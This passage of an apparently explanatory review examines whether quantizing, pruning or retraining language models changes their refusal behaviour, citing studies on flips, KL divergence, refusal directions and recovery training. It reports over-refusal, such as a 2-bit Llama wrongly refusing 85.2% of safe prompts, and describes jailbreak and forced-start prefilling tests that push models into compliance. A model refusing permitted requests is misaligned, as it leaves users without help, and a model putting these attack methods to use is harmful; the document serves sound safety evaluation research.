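This is compatible with the many flips in other studies. Accuracy loss shrinks in proportion to KL divergence, but flips shrink only with its square root, so cutting the divergence to a quarter cuts the accuracy loss to a quarter but only halves the flips. As a restructured model gets closer to its original, its accuracy therefore recovers well before its individual decisions do. Felicio observed the square-root relationship for flips in the Gemma 3 models, whose developers had also released versions trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. That training cut KL divergence to between 29%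 and 57% of its value under ordinary rounding, and flips to between 55% and 77%.

To address this, the quantization paper also sets a stricter standard, calling a model *distribution-lossless* if the average total variation is at most about 0.01. The two models' randomly sampled tokens could then agree 99% of the time, if the samples were paired to match as often as possible. Meeting this standard took between 5.0 and 6.6 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B made with another method, QTIP, kept 99.9% of the original's benchmark accuracy but had a total variation of about 0.046. At Felicio's ratio, that would mean nearly one changed decision in every twenty tokens.

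A model can keep its accuracy and still behave measurably differently. A copy of Qwen3-8B with 4.7 bits per weight matched the original's benchmark scores but wrote 2.2% more reasoning before answering mathematics problems. A distribution-lossless copy showed no such increase.

The paper then compared the distribution-lossless copy with the original model on 6,531 tokens of the original's replies to 15 varied prompts. The two models' most likely next token was the same 98.1% of the time. The differences in the remaining 1.9%, about 124 tokens, were stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation, and none introduced a factual error.

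Finding no errors among 124 flips is good evidence that most flips at this level are harmless, but the sample is too small to rule out rare errors. If flips are independent, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about one flip in 40 being an error. At a flip rate of 1.9%, independent flips would also leave only about 3 in 1,000 replies of 300 tokens without any flips. Felicio found that disagreements cluster, so the true number of replies without flips is probably higher, but most long replies would still differ somewhere from the original model's.

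### Harmless and harmful flips

A flip count counts every change equally. Felicio pruned the small model Gemma-3-4B with two methods that produced the same KL divergence on mathematics problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same number of flips. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also takes into account how strongly each weight's input is usually active, raised accuracy by 4.8 points. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* describes flips only as a warning that two models differ, which may or may not lead to visibly worse results.

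A change in a rare behaviour can have little effect on the flip rate, just as it can on the loss. In the earlier example, refusal openings were one reply token in 30,000. If a restructured model reversed all of them and changed nothing else, its flip rate would be 0.003%, far below the 1.9% of the distribution-lossless copy.

Felicio proves that the most probable token at a single position can change only if the total variation there is at least half the margin between the probabilities of the top two tokens. If a model opens a refusal with probability 0.99 and the next most likely opening has probability 0.01, the margin is 0.98, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.49. If total variation is below 0.49 at the opening of every refusal in a test set, none of the equally confident openings has flipped. This holds only for the requests in that set, and only when the program always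 picks the most probable token.

The direction of a change also matters. A count of flipped refusal labels combines harmful requests that the model now answers with harmless ones that it now declines.

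## Does refusal stay the same when quality and likelihood do?

Quantized copies, which usually get no further training after rounding, offer the simplest check on refusal. Two studies compared refusal with the kinds of score that engineers use to approve such copies. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) used scores for the quality of written answers, and Kaya (2026) used likelihood, which carries the same information as average loss.

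### Steady quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar tested six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each in up to nine formats. The 51 model-format pairs included six baselines and 45 quantized copies. Most copies used GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's quantization levels range from Q8_0, at about 8 bits per weight, down to Q2_K, at nominally 2. The other eleven copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the 4-bit values.

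Each pair answered 735 prompts for quality, including summaries, questions and coding tasks. The main score, BERTScore, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer in meaning. Another 468 prompts tested refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar calls a copy a *hidden danger* if

change in quality ≥ −2 points, and change in refusal rate ≤ −10 points

Nine copies met this rule. A tenth, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, met a looser version that lets quality fall by up to 5 points.

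| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
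| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The two largest losses are the least convincing. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which uses the same data, attributes the higher quality scores of the Llama-3.2-1B copies to degenerate, repetitive output, which anyone reading a few of the answers would probably have noticed. Kadadekar's rule also sets no upper limit on quality, so a rise of 8 points passes even though it shows change as clearly as a fall of 8 points. If quality had to stay within 2 points in either direction, five of the nine cases would remain, with losses of 12 to 23 points.

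The measured change in refusals also depends on how they are counted. The losses in the table appear to come from a search for refusal phrases, because some are larger than any change Kadadekar reports from the main judge, a language model that labelled the replies. By the judge's labels, no GPTQ copy's refusal rate moved by more than 51.4 points and no Q3_K_S copy's by more than 8.2, so the Q3_K_S case would miss the 10-point threshold. The phrase search and the judge gave refusal rates up to 65 points apart. Kadadekar had a second language model relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them, and all ten cases kept their classification, but two automated judges can make the same mistakes.

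The best evidence therefore comes from the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Their quality stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline, but they refused 12 to 23 points less often.

Kadadekar also looked for a quality measure that could stand in for a safety test. Within each model, he correlated quality scores with safety scores across the formats. In all 36 pairings of scores, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. BERTScore, for example, rose and fell with the refusal rate in three models and moved in the opposite direction in the other three.

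The mixed signs count against a strong relationship that holds for every model, but they don't show that the models really differ from one another. If quality and safety were unrelated, each of the six signs would be like a coin toss, and all six would agree only once in 32 times. Chance alone would therefore produce mixed signs in about 97% of pairings. Kadadekar accepts that the individual correlations rest on few data points and gives more weight to the ten cases.

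### A warning sign in the wording of refusals

The copies that refused less often also worded their refusals differently. In the damaged copies, the usual stock openings gave way to more varied ones, and the refusals became longer. Kadadekar built a screening score from four features of a copy's refusals: the share that use the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings (how evenly the refusals spread over them), and the average length. The score is

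Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled to run from 0 for the smallest change in the study to 1 for the largest. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the strength of the correlation between that feature and the loss of refusals. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, for a score of 0.43.

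With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen cleared 23 of the 45 copies and sent the rest, including all ten dangerous ones, for a direct safety test. However, Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies. Recomputing the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed, and other copies of the same model remained in the data. Kadadekar warns against using the score elsewhere without recalibrating it.

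Screening by format alone would have worked nearly as well as the score. Clearing every GGUF copy at 4 bits or more and testing the rest would have cleared 22 copies and caught all ten. Computing the score also requires replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals instead.

Kadadekar's quality measures compare texts, so none of these results shows how the average loss changed. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compared refusal with perplexity in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They left the weights unchanged and rounded the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. That corresponds to an increase in average loss of about 0.03 nats, less than the 0.04 that Draye and colleagues allowed when they made OLMo-7B's attention sparse.

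More severe rounding seems to destroy the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a fuller version of the study, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 7.6% of safe prompts before quantization and 85.2% with 2-bit keys and values. The quantized model also complied with 46.8% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before quantization. A test using only harmful requests would have missed the increase in wrongful refusals.

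### How many labels change at 8 bits

Kaya compared each of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to its quantized copies, prompt by prompt. In the *forced start*, a form of prefilling, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. In the *free start*, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. The models always picked the most probable token, and a language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

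Before testing 4-bit copies, Kaya ran the same weights twice and tested an 8-bit copy. The repeat runs gave identical text every time. The 8-bit copy had nearly the same loss as the original, within 0.002 nats per token, but it reproduced only 7% to 35% of the forced-start replies word for word. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B. Kaya calls this share *churn*.

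The overall rates of harmful replies barely changed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the replies to 54 prompts (9.6%) switched between harmful and not harmful, but the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 points, or 4 prompts. About 29 replies must therefore have become harmful and 25 must have stopped being harmful. Kaya attributes the switches to the forced opening, which leaves many replies almost evenly balanced between refusal and compliance, so one different early token can tip them either way.

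The 8-bit copy serves as a *null*, a comparison expected to show no real effect. It shows that a changed label on a single prompt is weak evidence of damage. When Kaya picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, even two runs of the original model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya therefore looks for a *shift*, a difference between the two models' overall rates. A small disturbance with no particular direction should change about as many replies in one direction as in the other.

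The 4-bit results show the difference between churn and shift. Labels changed for 101 prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 104 with Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, equal numbers of replies became harmful and stopped being harmful, so the total number of harmful replies stayed the same. In Qwen, 68 replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

With the forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand, without knowing which copy had produced them, and got a larger but less certain estimate of +19.4 points for this model. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply, which the judge tended to count as harmless and Kaya as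 harmful. The other two models showed no significant shift.

With the free start, Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. The original complied with 45.0% of the 400 new jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a shift of −10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Kaya had first noticed the shift on a separate set of 200 prompts, where it was −14.5 points, and used the new prompts to test it. The retest mattered for Qwen3-4B, whose shift shrank from +10.0 points on the first set to +3.8 on the new prompts and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

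Llama's copy refused more harmless requests when they were written in the style of a jailbreak, so it is not simply safer. On 210 such requests, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while on ordinary safe requests it hardly changed, which means the copy had become more sensitive to the style of writing. This comparison was exploratory, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for multiple tests, so the result is less secure than the drop in compliance. The other two models became less likely to refuse some harmless requests.

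Kaya's loss figures don't fit the idea that refusal simply declines with everything else when rounding weakens a model. They measure how well each copy predicts the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest increase in loss of the three models, 0.038 nats per token, but the largest free-start shift. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised Qwen2.5-3B's loss by 0.265 nats, nearly twice as much as the default format, but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged (−0.7 points).

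### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

A 4-bit copy differs from the original by a rounding error in every weight. Refusal might be sensitive to any error of that size, in which case each model would tend to shift in its own characteristic direction. Or the direction might depend on exactly which weights went up and which went down. To separate the two explanations, Kaya built models with artificial errors:

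W′ = W + aE

Here W is the original weights, E is the real rounding error and a is a scale. The 4-bit copy has a = 1. At a = −1 every error has the opposite sign, which Kaya calls the *mirror*. With four invented weights and a grid that allows only multiples of 0.1, the versions look like this:

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
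| Rounded | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mirrored | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Half-size | 0.215 | −0.105 | 0.485 | 0.09 |

The shuffled version keeps the same four errors but applies them to different weights. Kaya also made *Gaussian* versions, which replace the errors with random noise of the same total size. If only the errors' total size mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian models would shift in the same direction as the real copy.

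They didn't. For Qwen2.5-3B, where the real copy shifted by +6.2 points, three shuffled and three Gaussian models averaged +0.4 and the mirror gave −3.0. For Llama-3.2-3B, where the real shift was −10.3, the six random models averaged −1.1 and the mirror gave +3.7. Neither mirror result is significant alone, but both differ clearly from the real copy. The part of the shift that reverses with the sign of the error is

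½ [shift(E) − shift(−E)]

which comes to +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B.

A first-order approximation explains most of this. If g is the slope of the compliance rate with respect to the weights, a small error E changes the rate by about g · E, the sum over all weights of slope times error. Reversing the sign of E therefore reverses the change. Shuffling E makes it unrelated to g, so the change is as likely to be positive as negative.

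Kaya calls the shifts "rounding-specific", meaning that the particular set of errors determines the direction of the shift, not that rounding is worse than other disturbances of the same size. The six random versions of Llama-3.2-3B had an average shift close to zero, but individual shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real copy's shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could have come from the same distribution by chance. Qwen2.5-3B's real shift stands out more, at nearly three standard deviations. The three shuffled versions of Llama averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, which suggests that the sizes of the errors within each group of weights also matter.

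These figures qualify Peng and colleagues' finding that refusal stays steady when a small amount of random noise is added to the original weights. A user has only one noisy copy, and its refusal rate may change by several points even if the average across copies stays steady.

### Half the error, an eighth of the loss

The scaled versions show how refusal changes as the loss approaches the original model's. In the table, added loss is in nats per token, and the shift is the change in the rate of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

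| Scale of the error | Qwen2.5-3B: added loss | Qwen2.5-3B: forced-start shift | Llama-3.2-3B: added loss | Llama-3.2-3B: free-start shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (mirror) | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| ½ | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| 1 (real copy) | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| 2 | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B's loss rises by only 0.005 nats per token, yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts falls by 5.8 percentage points (p = 0.0022). On the text Kaya used, this raises perplexity from about 1.225 to 1.231. Few engineers would notice the increase in loss, which is an eighth of the tolerance Draye and colleagues set for OLMo-7B. Even the full 4-bit copy, whose loss rises by 0.038 nats, would have met that tolerance, although the loss and the tolerance come from different kinds of text.

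Halving the error cut Llama's added loss to about 13% of its full-error value, but its shift in refusal only to 56%. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures are 23% and 44%, though its shift at half the error is not significant on its own. The loss probably falls faster because the original model already predicts its own replies about as well as any nearby model could, so its loss is near a minimum. There, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, while the compliance rate changes roughly in proportion to the error. Shifts in refusal then shrink with the square root of the added loss, as Felicio's flips did with the square root of KL divergence. Cutting the loss tolerance to a quarter would therefore halve the shift at best.

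The half-size model is an experimental tool that nobody ships. It also became *less* compliant, so it isn't an example of lost safety. But it is evidence that a refusal rate can change by several points while the loss barely changes, and you can't tell from the loss whether the rate rose or fell.

### Why the refusal direction survives

At each layer, a transformer represents its current state as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kaya and Kadadekar both build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in this space. To find it, researchers average the states for many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

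r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The *projection* of a state onto r measures how far the state lies along that direction. Models tend to refuse when the projection is high, and removing the direction from a model's states makes the model comply.

Kadadekar found that quantization barely changed this direction, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. The *cosine similarity* between the directions before and after quantization, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy. Kaya cites an earlier study by Chhabra and Khalili that found values above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ copies.

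The definition of r explains how the direction can survive a change in behaviour. Suppose quantization adds the same vector v to every state. Then

(μ_harmful + v) − (μ_harmless + v) = r

and the cosine similarity is exactly 1. But if v points partly against r, every projection falls. Say a model refuses when the projection exceeds 3, and quantization lowers all projections by 0.8. Requests that used to lie between 3 and 3.8 now get an answer. (The threshold is invented; a real model has no such clean boundary.) Averaging over many prompts also removes errors that differ from prompt to prompt, although those errors can tip single decisions.

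Kaya measured the projections, and the results partly fit this picture. In 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, which became more compliant under a forced start, the projection fell by 0.80. It fell by 0.36 at half the error and by 2.16 at twice the error, and it rose slightly in the mirror. In 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, which became less compliant, the projection rose by 0.13.

The projection still fails to predict compliance. It fell by 0.61 in Qwen2.5-3B's MXFP4 copy and by 0.66 in one of the Gaussian models, but neither became more compliant. With the free start, it fell by 1.42 in the default 4-bit copy, more than with the forced start, but behaviour didn't shift. The version of Llama with doubled error had the largest drop in compliance of any version, yet its projection moved in the opposite direction from the ordinary 4-bit copy's. Across all versions, the correlation between projection and compliance was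 −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047).

Other internal measurements have done no better. Kadadekar found that neurons which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts have 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of copies that refused normally. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* reports that AWQ made the first token of a reply less certain and GPTQ made it more certain, yet both methods produced hidden dangers.

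How well a model recognises danger can also be a poor guide to how often it refuses. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) read out which words a model was internally ready to use just before it began its reply. They computed how often a randomly chosen dangerous prompt activated more safety-related words than a harmless one did, so 1 would mean perfect recognition and 0.5 chance. Rounding to 8 bits changed this figure by at most 0.011 in six models. Rounding to 4 bits lowered it from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, but that model's share of harmful replies also fell, from 20.4% to 18.8%. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, recognition was almost perfect, at 0.976, although an automated grader counted 34.5% of its replies as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader penalised the model for offering safe alternatives after a warning.

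*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, offers another promising explanation for the loss of refusals when keys and values are quantized. Some channels (single entries in the stored lists of numbers) take extreme values, and the rounding grid has to stretch to fit them. According to the paper, refusal suffers if the channels that carry it overlap with these outliers, which depends on the model. Whether this explanation also holds for rounded weights is an open question.

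### Why audits disagree

Most audits of quantization don't find a general loss of refusal. In the largest, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 replies from nine chat models. Rounding to 4 bits with AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time before quantization and 36.0% after. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

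The audits disagree partly because they count different things. A lower attack success rate can mean that a model is safer, or that it now refuses harmless requests too, like Kaya's Llama copy. Counting only lost refusals can hide new ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six models 100 harmful prompts each and report that quantization erodes refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, 21 of the 100 decisions changed, and five of those were lost refusals. The other 16 must have been new refusals, so the model refused 11 more requests than before. Across all six models at 4 bits, 34 refusals disappeared and 46 appeared. Li and colleagues also counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so some of the changes in both directions may only reflect different wording.

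The audits also test different copies, even when the model and method have the same names. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. In Kadadekar's study, the model's refusal rate fell by about 21 points under GPTQ and 23 under AWQ. In Kaya's, the GPTQ copy complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, and the AWQ copy showed no significant shift. The prompts and judges differed, which could explain much of the disagreement. But Kaya and Kadadekar also used different software to make the copies, and each copy has its own rounding errors. If the direction of a shift depends on those errors, two copies made with the same method at the same precision can shift in opposite directions.

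Kaya found the same thing within one study. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). The GGUF format Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. Q4_K_M's higher precision doesn't explain the lack of a significant shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because another format with the same 5 bits per weight did shift that model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Llama and Mistral models, partly with human raters, and likewise found no method consistently the safest at 4 bits. At 2 bits, methods that round groups of weights together did best.

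Starting strength matters as well. Think of the *margin* of a refusal as the amount by which the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study by Wu and colleagues found that quantization changes margins roughly as

m′ ≈ c m + b

with c usually below 1, and that this formula predicts how many decisions flip in 16 language models. Multiplying by c shrinks every margin without changing its sign, so a model that always picks the most probable token would decide as before. The offset b pushes all decisions the same way and can produce a shift in the refusal rate. In the small decision model that *Sirius-Tiamat* examines, the damage was mostly an offset with growing noise, and shrinkage played little part.

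*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gets by with noise alone. It studied reward models, which score replies for use in training, and modelled the probability that a decision flips as

P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the typical size of the noise. At a margin of 1σ this gives 16%, and at 3σ about 0.1%. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips happened at margins below 2σ. In Kaya's terms, noise of this kind mainly causes churn and an offset causes a shift, so a copy can have plenty of one and little of the other.

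On all three accounts, confident decisions should rarely change. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a 4-bit copy of one decision model changed 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original had given with at least 90% confidence. If refusal works in the same way, a model that refuses firmly should lose few refusals, and a model that only just refuses could lose many, which fits the results for SmolLM3-3B. Jailbreaks and forced starts push the margin of firm refusals towards zero, where rounding can reverse them.

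Random sampling also exposes weak refusals. Suppose the model refuses with probability σ(m), where σ is now the logistic function, and quantization shrinks the margin m from 3 to 2.1. Refusal is still the most probable choice, but the chance of complying on any one attempt rises from 4.7% to 10.9%. Prasad and Pal found that higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, caused more instability than quantization did, and that the two effects generally didn't amplify each other. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes an example in which lowering the temperature of a Llama 2 chat model from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into compliance.

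Nearly all these models are small. Kadadekar's largest has 7 billion parameters and Kaya's has 4 billion, and refusal may change less in larger models. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly on any rate after correction for multiple tests. Nothing Kaya measured predicted which 4-bit copies would change.

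## Does further training after a structural change bring refusal back?

Removing whole layers or replacing the attention mechanism damages a model far more than rounding does, so engineers have to retrain the model before it is usable. This training could restore refusal along with everything else. It could also weaken refusal, because most training text shows requests being answered and very little shows refusals.

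### Four models with missing layers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and then gave them recovery training. They chose the layers to remove with a score called *Block Influence*:

influence = 1 − cos(input, output)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the state that enters a layer and the state that leaves it. A layer that barely changes the direction of the state scores near zero, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring layers first. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost 2 of their 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28. The number of layers removed differs because the researchers wanted damage they could still measure. With four layers removed, Llama scored at chance level on five of the six abilities they tracked.

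Even these cuts were so severe that the models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and function calling (writing a correct command for another program). The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Lost fluency may explain part of this drop. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if one of 27 stock phrases appeared near the start, so gibberish counted as compliance.

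The recovery data came in six pools, covering structured output, function calling, instructions, mathematics, safety and general questions. The safety pool mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The unpruned model had written the answers in every pool, so the training taught each pruned model to imitate its original. Dhoka and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a million tokens among the pools. One gave every pool the same amount, and another gave more to the abilities that pruning had damaged most. A third used a planner that ran 21 short trials to predict which mixture would restore the most ability.

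The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B differ sharply. The harmless prompts in this test are worded like unsafe ones, which is why the original model refuses so many of them. The balanced score is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones. The figures marked "about" follow from the published balanced scores and damage figures.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Share of safety data | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score, relative to original |
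|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 97% | 51% | 1.00 |
| Equal shares | 17% | about 99% | 59% | 0.96 |
| Shares by damage | about 5% | about 68% | 9% | 1.09 |
| Planner | none | 50% | 6% | 0.99 |

After recovery training with equal shares, the pruned model reproduced the original's refusals and over-refusals. When trained without safety data, it refused half the unsafe prompts. The pruned models had refused between 29% and 51% before any recovery training, so training without safety data raised Qwen's refusal rate by at most 21 percentage points, and possibly not at all.

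The balanced score hides these changes. By that measure the planner's model kept 99% of the original's safety, because the fall in refusals of unsafe prompts and the fall in over-refusals cancelled out. Relying on the score also misdirected the training. Pruning had lowered Qwen's balanced score by only 20%, so the rule that allocates tokens according to damage gave few to the safety pool. Dhoka and colleagues recommend always reporting the two rates separately. They leave open which version is preferable, and a user annoyed by a model that refuses half of all harmless but alarmingly worded questions might well choose the planner's.

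Refusals came back quickly when the training data included them. After a million tokens in equal shares, the four models' balanced scores were between 96% and 104% of the originals', while mathematics had recovered to between 15% and 38%. After 4.48 million tokens, mathematics had reached between 29% and 58%. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, since a model would then have much less to relearn than for mathematics.

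All the Qwen versions had the same missing layers and trained the same kind of added weights, so the differences among them come from the data. But Dhoka and colleagues did not train an unpruned model on the same recovery data, so the planner's Qwen may refuse less because layers are missing or because its training data contained no refusals. The researchers also did not match average loss, and mathematics performance was still far below the original level in every version.

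### Converted attention

The data used to retrain models after conversion to linear attention usually contain hardly any refusals. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted three Qwen3 models, keeping a quarter of the attention layers. They trained the models on 2.3 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, first aligning the new layers with the old and then reducing the converted models' KL divergence from the originals. The smallest converted model scored 55.9 on common-sense tasks, compared with 58.5 for the original, and was twice as good as the original at finding facts in texts of 128,000 tokens.

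Chen, Thai and colleagues warn that such training may diminish instruction-following and alignment behaviours, and they call this a shortcoming of all existing methods for converting models to hybrid attention. Their warning is a reasonable inference from the text used in training, but their main tests covered common sense and recall, and they did not measure refusal.

Raje and colleagues had the converted model write its own replies while the original model scored every token. The prompts came from mathematics, general instructions and artificial retrieval tasks, and the evaluations cover common sense, retrieval and reasoning. If the prompts had included harmful requests, this method would have compared the two models at the point where a refusal begins.

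A much smaller conversion is the clearest case of an ability that average loss does not track. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers of Qwen3-0.6B-Base on a single graphics card. Aligning the new layers with the old ones cut the loss from 9.48 to 4.13 nats, but the model scored 25.5% on C-Eval, a four-option Chinese knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Further training to match the original model's next-token probabilities brought the loss to within 0.128 nats of the original's, but the score rose only to 28.8%, compared with 50.6% for the original.

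To find out what was missing, Bao wrote 161 new questions and asked each one four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that knows the answer changes its letter to match, while a model that always picks A is right on exactly one version in four. The converted model picked A 81% of the time. On 106 of the 161 questions, it gave the same letter in all four versions.

Bao concluded that the conversion had damaged the link between the model's knowledge and the letter it has to print. Web text rarely contains multiple-choice questions, so matching the original on web text had not repaired that link. A thousand more training steps repaired it, using questions that the original answered correctly in every order of the options, and some poetry and translation. The C-Eval score rose to 41.3%, and the number of questions that the model answered with the same letter in all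 four versions fell to 47.

Meanwhile, the loss on general text rose from 2.939 to 2.976 nats, and KL divergence from 0.160 to 0.196. An engineer choosing between the two versions by either measure would have picked the one that kept answering A.

Some knowledge may have been lost as well. Bao did not test whether the model could rank the answers without their letters, and the repaired model still scored about nine points below the original. The result is still relevant to refusal, which also depends on a few tokens in a format that web text seldom contains. A converted model might recognise a harmful request but fail to begin its reply with a refusal.

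Bao converted a base model, repaired it and only then trained in a persona, a digital assistant called Qingyi. The C-Eval score after that training was 41.8%, practically the same as before, which means that a converted model can learn a persona without losing other abilities. Bao also reports that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but the experiment does not show that a persona, or a habit of refusing, would survive the conversion itself, because Bao added the persona afterwards. Bao lists unstable refusal under random sampling among the model's limitations.

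### Harmless training on an unchanged structure

Training a model without restructuring it isolates the effect of training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with human-written answers. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the written answers, while half of the distillation objective was to match the next-token probabilities of a larger chat model from the same family.

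They also varied the format. The chat format marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin, and the plain format omits these markers. They then tested all the finished models on harmful requests in the chat format. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, one of the study's four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning, plain | Fine-tuning, chat | Distillation, plain | Distillation, chat |
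|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 20.4% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

No kind of training lowered the attack success rate, and some raised it, even though the models had all their layers and the training data contained no harmful examples. Distillation raised the rate more than fine-tuning did in Llama, and about as much in Qwen. Training in the chat format was usually worse than training in the plain format, sometimes by a wide margin. On another test, SORRY-Bench, distillation raised the attack success rate on Gemma from 16.0% to 19.2% in the plain format and to 51.4% in the chat format.

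Budathoki and colleagues suspect that harmless conversations in the chat format weaken the association between the turn markers and refusal. They name the student's format as the main cause, but their results suggest that the combination of student and teacher formats matters more. Attack success rose by at most 2.3 points when only the student used the chat format, and by up to 35.3 points when the teacher used it too. For Llama on HarmBench, it rose by 17.6 points when both used a plain format, more than with a mixed pair. Perhaps students learned less from teachers whose format differed from their own.

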